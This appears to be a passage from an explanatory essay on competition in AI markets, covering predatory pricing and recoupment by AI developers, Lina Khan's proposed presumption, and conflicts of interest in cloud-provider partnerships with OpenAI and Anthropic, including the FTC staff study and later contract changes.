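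The source of any subsidy also matters. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its shareholders can get a return only if AI becomes profitable enough. Google can pay for cheap AI out of its advertising profits, and Sherwood News suggests that it can treat AI as a loss leader while developers without another business cannot. Even if Google never recovered its losses on AI, it might gain if low prices kept people from leaving its search engine. A court that looked only for a later rise in the price of Gemini would miss that gain. Microsoft could have a similar reason to accept losses on AI, to protect its Office programs.

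### Earning the money back

A second hypothetical case shows roughly how long a predator would need to recover its losses. A developer loses $10 a month on each of 10 million subscribers for two years, or $2.4 billion in total. After its rivals leave the market, it charges $5 a month above the competitive price. The extra $600 million a year covers its losses in four years. With interest at 10%, the losses grow to about $2.6 billion by the end of the second year, and recovery takes nearly six years.

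If the competitive price is $30, these subscribers first pay $20 and then $35. The first $10 of the increase stops the losses, and only the last $5 recoups earlier ones. May Habib, the chief executive of the AI company Writer, told Axios that developers will raise prices after going public "because they have to", but they will recoup nothing if the increases only cover their costs.

The example also assumes that no subscribers leave when the price goes up. If a quarter left, recovering the losses would take nearly nine years, and if half left, about twenty. Predatory pricing could therefore be profitable only if something kept customers from leaving and new competitors from entering for most of a decade.

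*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost, because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. The two economists expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. They added that data, skilled staff and computing power were all hard to obtain. They wrote that developers might attempt predatory pricing, though they accused no company of it, and recommended that regulators investigate pricing.

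Three years later, their argument holds up better for the group of leading companies than for any single leader. OpenAI was clearly ahead in 2023, but Anthropic overtook it in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's growth then slowed from 144% a quarter to 47%, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes partly to a "rough patch" in the quality of its models relative to rivals'. A lead that can disappear in a few months is a poor basis for an investment that takes six years to pay off. Yet the three companies that Vipra and Korinek placed at the front in 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were also the three largest developers in 2026. Scale seems to have made it hard for other companies to join this group, but it hasn't stopped the companies in it from overtaking each other.

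Chips and data centres are scarce, and few newcomers could match the roughly $600 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing by 2030. But a company that priced below cost to drive out rivals would find it difficult to remove their computing capacity from the market. If OpenAI or Anthropic failed, another developer could rent its data centres.

Business customers can leave easily. Sherwood News describes companies switching to whichever model is cheapest that day, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Jeremy Kahn puts its contracted future revenue at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, less than it took in during the following quarter. Anthropic is trying to keep customers longer by offering cheaper tokens to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years. These discounts deserve more suspicion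 than plain price cuts because they make it harder for a rival to win the customer later. Consumers may be more reluctant to switch, particularly if a chatbot has stored years of their conversations and uses them to improve its answers.

Chinese and open-weight models are probably the greatest obstacle to recouping losses. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone with enough computing power run it. A price war can't drive such a model out of the market, because other companies can keep selling it even if its developer fails. The obstacle is smaller for the most capable models, where Chinese developers are still somewhat behind and prices have held up. OpenAI's flagship now costs 25 times as much per input token as its cheapest model, up from five times before the price cuts. Khan suggests that a company may recover its losses on one product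 by charging more for another, which would apply here. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell flagship models, so a high price for one is not yet evidence that it exceeds the competitive level.

### Khan's presumption applied to AI

Khan's 2017 proposal would avoid most of these difficulties because it drops the recoupment requirement for dominant platforms. Whether it applied to a company would then depend on whether that company passed her suggested threshold of 40%.

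OpenAI passes the market-share threshold in chatbots if ChatGPT still has the share of about 75% that Barnett gave for December 2025. Anthropic may pass it in services for business. Axios reports that Anthropic received most of the AI spending recorded by Ramp, a company that tracks business expenses, though Ramp's data cover only part of the market. No company seems to pass the threshold in cloud computing, where Synergy Research Group put Amazon at about 30% of the world market in mid-2025, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%.

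The presumption would therefore apply mainly to OpenAI's consumer plans. Anthropic may be dominant by Khan's standard, but its average price is far above its cost of serving customers. The presumption would not apply to Google because its chatbot has too small a market share, even though Google can draw on its other businesses to cover losses for longer than OpenAI can. A court could apply the presumption to Google only by counting its dominance in search, and it would then have to explain why a large share of one market should restrict prices in another.

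OpenAI could then offer a business justification, and the ones Khan lists favor a young industry. She would accept low prices that compensate buyers for the risk of trying something new, which fits a chatbot in its early years. She would also accept them while a company builds up to an efficient scale, as in the first invented case, where the developer turned a loss into a profit merely by selling twice as many tokens.

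Falling costs would excuse still more below-cost pricing. Suppose a developer sells tokens at half of what inference costs it, and its costs fall 10-fold a year, the rate at which Andreessen Horowitz estimates prices are falling. Its costs would drop below that price in less than four months. Khan would allow such pricing only if the price was at the competitive level, but that level is low in a price war with Chinese developers.

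The defence that a company is only matching a competitor's price is easier to dispute. OpenAI's Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs $0.435 and $0.87, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI is therefore undercutting DeepSeek, not just matching it, for any customer who sends in more than about 1.4 tokens for each one the model produces, as someone summarising long documents would. And if OpenAI cuts its prices because it expects Anthropic to do the same, each company can claim to be matching the other while both sell at a loss.

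Khan's presumption would apply most strongly to a company that held most of the market and still sold a subscription for less than the cost of inference years after reaching an efficient scale, with no competitor charging less. OpenAI's consumer plans could come to fit that description, but for now OpenAI can respond that Google charges less, at $4.99.

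## Whether cloud partnerships create conflicts of interest

In its inquiry into AI partnerships, the FTC found contracts that gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google the means to favour their partners and to learn from them while competing with them. It did not establish that any of the three had harmed a rival. Since then, AI developers have become freer to choose their cloud providers, while the providers have bought larger stakes in developers and released more models of their own.

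### What the contracts said

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to supply information, which they did until September. In the resulting report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They also removed confidential details, so readers often learn that "at least one" provider did something but not which one.

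Press reports and company announcements put the sums as follows at the time:

| Partnership | Provider's investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Staff called cloud providers' investments in AI labs circular spending, because much of the money returns to the providers as payment for cloud services. At least one provider had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate. But one provider's internal list of reasons for a partnership began with the chance of a large cloud commitment.

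Circular spending can let a cloud provider buy a stake in an AI developer at a discount. Suppose the provider invests $4 billion, the developer spends all of it on the provider's cloud, and supplying that computing costs the provider $2.5 billion. The provider has then bought a $4 billion stake for $2.5 billion, which an ordinary investor could not do. The advantage disappears when chips are scarce, because the provider could have sold the same computing to another customer for $4 billion.

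The developers also received discounts, some significantly larger than the ones the providers advertised. Google, for example, publicly offered about 56% off certain AI machines to customers who committed for three years. Staff did not collect data on the discounts that other large customers negotiate privately, so they could not tell whether partners paid less than non-partners of the same size.

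Some contracts restricted what the developer could do outside the partnership. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better model for its own customers. This parity clause resembles the FTC's main charge against Amazon, which is that Amazon punishes merchants who offer lower prices on other sites.

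The providers also learned a great deal about their partners. Several contracts gave them access to the developers' models and methods, and one provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one provider planned to train its models on outputs from its partner's models. One provider could follow its partner's weekly revenue and customer numbers, and one expected a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

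### How closely they match Khan's argument

FTC staff named three areas to watch: access to computing power and engineers, the cost of changing cloud providers, and the providers' access to sensitive information. Khan raised a version of each in her 2017 article.

Khan's argument about access to information is the one that most closely fits cloud partnerships. She described how Amazon could see what sold on Marketplace and which start-ups were using more of its cloud. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could see more than that about their partners, but the partners agreed to this in deals that also gave them billions of dollars. Companies without a partnership have a stronger complaint. All three providers run services that offer many developers' models, and at least one provider compared the use of its own models with that of outside developers' models when making business decisions.

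The documents show a shortage of computing power but don't establish its cause. One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. According to another document, the shortage arose because "a few large customers" with steep discounts were hoarding chips. Any large customer could have hoarded chips, whether or not the provider had invested in it. To support Khan's argument, the FTC would need evidence that a provider turned start-ups away to help its partner.

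As evidence of switching costs, staff pointed to OpenAI's move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The companies announced the move in July 2019, and a change to OpenAI's public code in December 2020, labelled "move to azure", suggested that the work was still going on 17 months later. This evidence is thin, because the change was to the code for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and OpenAI may have had no reason to hurry. Specialised chips are probably a bigger obstacle to switching. Amazon and Google rent out the chips they design only through their own clouds, and a developer that leaves has to rewrite the software that runs on them.

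The case of Amazon's merchants differs in one important way, because Amazon did not own shares in the sellers of stuffed-animal pillows. A cloud provider that owns part of an AI lab loses some of the gain from taking the lab's customers, because its stake earns less. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, so moving a dollar of profit from OpenAI to its own models would leave it about 73 cents better off. The stake weakens Microsoft's motive to harm OpenAI but does not remove it. Harming OpenAI would also put Microsoft's cloud sales to it at risk.

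A cloud provider's stake in its partner gives it more reason to treat developers without a partnership badly. Suppose the provider gives one of them poor service, and that developer loses customers worth $100 million a year in profit. If $30 million of that profit goes to the provider's own models and $50 million to a partner in which it holds 27%, the provider gains $43.5 million, compared with $30 million without the stake. If the provider also loses $35 million in profit because the injured developer buys less computing, the poor service is profitable only because of the stake.

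### The benefits of integration

Khan's critics argue that close ties between suppliers and customers often make both more productive. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, work out when this would be true of a model developer and a company that builds an application on its model. The application company chooses how much effort to put into adapting the model. Experience makes further work on the same model easier, but in a second period a rival developer offers another model.

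If the two companies merge, the application no longer pays a licence fee. First-period effort is then (1 + η)θ/2c, where θ is revenue per unit of use, η measures how open the model is and c is the cost of adapting it. Before the merger, the fee w is subtracted from revenue, so the formula has θ − w instead of θ. In the paper's numerical example, θ is 5 and the high fee is 2.5, so the merger doubles effort if openness stays the same. But the merger also ties the application to the developer's model later, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Consumers and the merged company both gain if experience with one model is valuable enough, but both can lose if it is not.

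In a cloud partnership, discounted computing works roughly like removing the fee in the model, and an exclusivity clause works like the tie. This suggests that a partnership with the discount but not the exclusivity would keep much of the benefit with less harm. Xu and colleagues find something similar in an extension, where letting the merged company use the rival's model for some of its work does more good than a complete tie. But their model includes no cloud provider or chip shortage, so it cannot show how a partnership would affect other developers that need the same machines.

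### What officials made of the evidence

All five commissioners voted to publish the staff report, according to the FTC. Khan said it showed how such partnerships can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", a stronger claim than any the staff made in the report.

The two Republican commissioners objected to the study's section on areas to watch. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He pointed out that the study had taken a year and covered only three partnerships, and that the staff had said they could not analyse the effect on competition.

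Ferguson's criticism of the staff's predictions is fair, but it does not undermine their account of the contract terms, which came largely from the companies' own documents. He was glad to see those terms published. He also thought that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the large technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to stop them from protecting themselves by controlling AI developers. He and Khan therefore both saw a possible conflict of interest, though he was more concerned with the partners' independence and she with access for everyone else.

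Holyoak (2025) shared Ferguson's objections in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She wrote that the study left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets, and suggested that the FTC might next ask whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech.

Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after he signed his statement. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an article by the US law firm Troutman, called the staff report's significance uncertain because the new administration was prioritizing AI innovation. The FTC has announced no case over the three partnerships. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, but CBS News reported that the subpoenas concerned consumer protection.

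Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same three partnerships and decided it could not review any of them as a merger. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's UK sales were too small for Amazon's investment to qualify, and that the two companies' combined share of supply was too low. In November 2024 it ruled that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. The European Commission had also decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

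These decisions do not resolve Khan's argument, because merger law concerns whether one company has gained influence or control over another, and a cloud provider can give outsiders worse terms without controlling its partner. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that the European Commission itself counted partnerships among the possible sources of market power in a 2024 analysis of generative AI.

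### What has changed since the study

The concern about exclusivity is now much weaker. After Microsoft and OpenAI reached an agreement in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that Azure would remain the only cloud through which OpenAI could sell other companies direct access to its models. But in February 2026, OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action.

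Two months later the companies changed their agreement again. OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to its technology is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). By October OpenAI's models were also coming to Google Cloud, which put them on all three large American clouds (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Microsoft kept some privileges. OpenAI's products still normally reach Azure first, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. But OpenAI loosened its terms three times between January 2025 and April 2026, which makes it hard to argue that it was locked in.

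Anthropic has spread its computing too. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among its suppliers.

However, the spending commitments have grown much larger. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Anthropic has promised Google Cloud $200 billion over five years, according to the finance site Parameter, while Google has pledged to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. The spending commitment is at least five times the investment, so most of the money must come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. Circular spending therefore explains less of this deal than it did of deals in 2024, when the promised sums were closer to the investments. The commitments themselves are now a stronger tie, because a developer with large contracts at several clouds can choose between them for new work but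 cannot easily leave any of them.

The providers have also invested in each other's partners. Amazon completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July and held about 5% of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the *Financial Times*. It had already invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic's IPO* (Liyanage, 2026). Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

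A provider with stakes in both leading independent developers has less reason to sabotage either. It may also prefer that they not compete too fiercely on price, since it shares in the profits of both. A small developer with no provider investment now faces suppliers that own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cloud revenue gives the providers another reason to treat their partners well. Prior (2026) reports from Microsoft's accounts that the company took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's revenue. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%. Microsoft could lose far more by driving OpenAI to another cloud than by letting OpenAI win some customers from Microsoft's own models.

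The concern about sensitive information has grown because cloud providers now compete more directly with their partners. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes advanced models that Microsoft introduced in June. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

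Amazon already had its own models when the FTC began its study, so the conflict is not new. Ergo also seems to compete more with cheap Chinese models than with Anthropic's best. There is no public evidence that Amazon used anything it learned from Anthropic to build Ergo. But outsiders would have little chance of finding out if it had, and FTC staff had already asked how the providers share information between their cloud, investment and AI teams, which they listed as an open question.

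### When a developer cuts off its customer

In the clearest documented case of a supplier using its position against a competitor, the supplier was an AI developer, not a cloud provider. Anthropic cut off Windsurf and said it did so because OpenAI planned to buy the company. Brookings suspects another motive, because Anthropic was then promoting Claude Code to the same customers.

Later events support Anthropic's explanation. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition, another coding company, bought Windsurf in July 2025, and Windsurf regained access to Claude. Cognition also competed with Claude Code, so Anthropic was evidently willing to supply a rival in coding tools as long as it did not belong to OpenAI. Even so, Windsurf lost a key input at short notice for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

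*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models when a developer would do this deliberately, or would more quietly give a rival slower service or fewer features. Worse service for rivals brings customers to the developer's own application, but the developer loses the fees of rivals who leave. Discrimination is profitable when the developer earns a high margin on its application, charges little for access to its model, and has rivals who are slow to switch. By this reasoning, Anthropic has the strongest motive in coding, where Claude Code is a large business. However, Besanson assumes a single supplier and accepts that the motive weakens when an application can easily change models, as many can.

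The same calculation applies to a cloud provider, with computing fees in place of model fees. AI developers are in one way a harder target than application companies, because they spend so much on computing that losing them would noticeably reduce the provider's revenue. But they may find it harder to leave if they have written their software for the provider's chips.

### Separation or equal treatment

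Structural separation would require Amazon, Microsoft and Google each to give up either its cloud business or its own AI models, which include Amazon's Ergo and Google's Gemini. Selling their shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would not be enough, because they would still compete with their customers. A strict version would require them to sell those shares as well, since a provider with no models of its own could still favour a developer it partly owned.

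The main objection to separation is that it could reduce the number of AI developers. A stand-alone Gemini company would lose the funding from Google's other businesses and need outside money on the scale that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised. A ban on cloud providers holding stakes in AI labs would exclude the investors who have supplied much of that money. Khan's proposal also probably would not apply, because no cloud provider seems to reach the 40% threshold she suggested for below-cost pricing.

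A nondiscrimination duty would let the companies keep their models and their stakes. Each cloud provider would have to offer outside developers buying on similar terms the same prices, chips and waiting times it gives its partner or its own AI teams. Besanson proposes a similar duty for AI developers, covering access to their models and requiring equal quality of service and disclosure of who may use restricted models.

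As with the rule that Brookings favours, the difficulty is deciding which customers are alike. Anthropic's promise of $200 billion over five years justifies a lower price than a start-up would pay to rent chips for a week, but a regulator would have to decide how much lower. It would also have to decide who waits when chips run short. Otherwise, a provider could comply with the rule on price and still serve its partner first, which outsiders would struggle to detect. Equal terms also would not stop a provider from studying the data of every developer it serves. Preventing this would require a separate rule to keep customers' data away from the provider's own AI teams, and regulators would need access to the provider's internal records to enforce it.
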